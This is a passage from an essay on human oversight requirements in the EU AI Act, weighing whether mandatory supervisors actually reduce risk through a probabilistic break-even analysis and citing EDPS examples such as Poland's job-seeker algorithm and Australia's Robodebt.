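| AI in machinery | Not directly |

The hospital's scan-reading tool would therefore probably come under Article 14 in August 2028. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit the Act's requirements for such products because other EU law already gives equal or better protection.

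Regulators need only take the high-risk requirements "into account" when they write aviation rules on AI safety components, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*. For machinery, the Commission can instead add requirements under the machinery law, as SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* explains. Article 14 therefore does not directly apply to several of the systems whose supervisors have the least time to act.

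The delay is partly due to late technical standards. A company that follows the Act's harmonised standards can presume that it complies with the corresponding requirements. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

The amendments also changed the Act's rule on "AI literacy", which was already in force. Companies must take measures to support the AI knowledge of staff who operate these systems, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Adelard sets a higher standard for nuclear operators, who should be able to do the task themselves, by hand or with conventional tools.

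### Should the law require a supervisor?

The best safety argument for mandatory oversight is that nobody knows *q* when a new system goes into service. Suppose *q* is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.00001. With an *m* of 0.3 and a *w* of 0.0001, a supervisor who checks everything reduces the risk by 0.0006 per demand if *q* is 0.001, and adds about 0.00009 if *q* is 0.00001. Having the supervisor is the safer choice at these even odds, and remains so as long as the chance that *q* is 0.001 is above about 13%.

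That advantage doesn't last. If the machine handles 3,000 demands without an error of its own, the chance that it is the worse one drops from 50% to about 5%, and having the supervisor check everything adds to the expected risk. The company should then consider consulting the supervisor only on request. A law requiring permanent checking would keep the supervisor in place even after the checks stopped reducing risk. A better rule might require close supervision at first, set a date for reviewing it, and restart the process after a major software update or a move to new conditions.

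The calculation includes only two possible values of *q*, and a real machine may have rare failures that 3,000 demands would not reveal. This is a reason to keep someone who can stop the system even after the routine checks end.

Accountability is a separate argument for having a human supervisor. People harmed by an automated decision may reasonably want a person to answer for it, and a company may take more care if one of its managers is responsible. But the responsible person doesn't have to be the operator. A manager who approves the system, sets its limits and can withdraw it from service has far more control over the risk than an operator with three seconds to respond. An article in Harvard's JOLT Digest argues that a human presence is not enough. It proposes duties for developers to show that their systems are technically robust, for organisations using them to make collaboration between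 people and AI genuine, and for both to monitor and report failures.

In its 2025 warning, the EDPS lists false assumptions that can make oversight an empty formality. Several of its examples from public administration show how an organisation can make a supervisor useless. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to decide how much help each job seeker got. Staff could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, staff were supposed to review automated demands to repay welfare benefits, but their targets rewarded the number of demands they issued, and many of the demands went out without a proper review.

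In both schemes the supervisors' *m* may have been close to 1 for reasons largely unrelated to their skill. The EDPS also cites an experiment with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. They were no more likely to follow fair AI recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests first. Supervisors who share their employer's priorities may be slow to correct a machine that serves those priorities.

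The EDPS does not conclude that oversight should be abandoned, but treats it as one safeguard among several. It adopts four conditions for effective oversight: the supervisor must have the means to intervene, the information to judge the system's decisions, real authority to override them, and intentions that fit the role. These conditions are sensible, but a supervisor could meet all four and still fail the break-even test. Even with excellent information, full authority and the best intentions, the supervisor in the second invented case would spoil more than ten correct outputs for every error caught.

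Article 14 seems to allow a better arrangement. It requires people to be able to monitor, override and stop a system, but except for remote identification it doesn't generally require them to approve each output. A company that consulted its supervisor on request, as in the third case, could probably comply if the supervisor could also monitor the system and step in at any time. The standards still in preparation could go further and have companies report measured values of *m* and *w*. This would be a considerable burden, since showing that *w* is below 0.0001 takes about 30,000 correct outputs with none spoiled, and a small manufacturer might not handle that many in a year.
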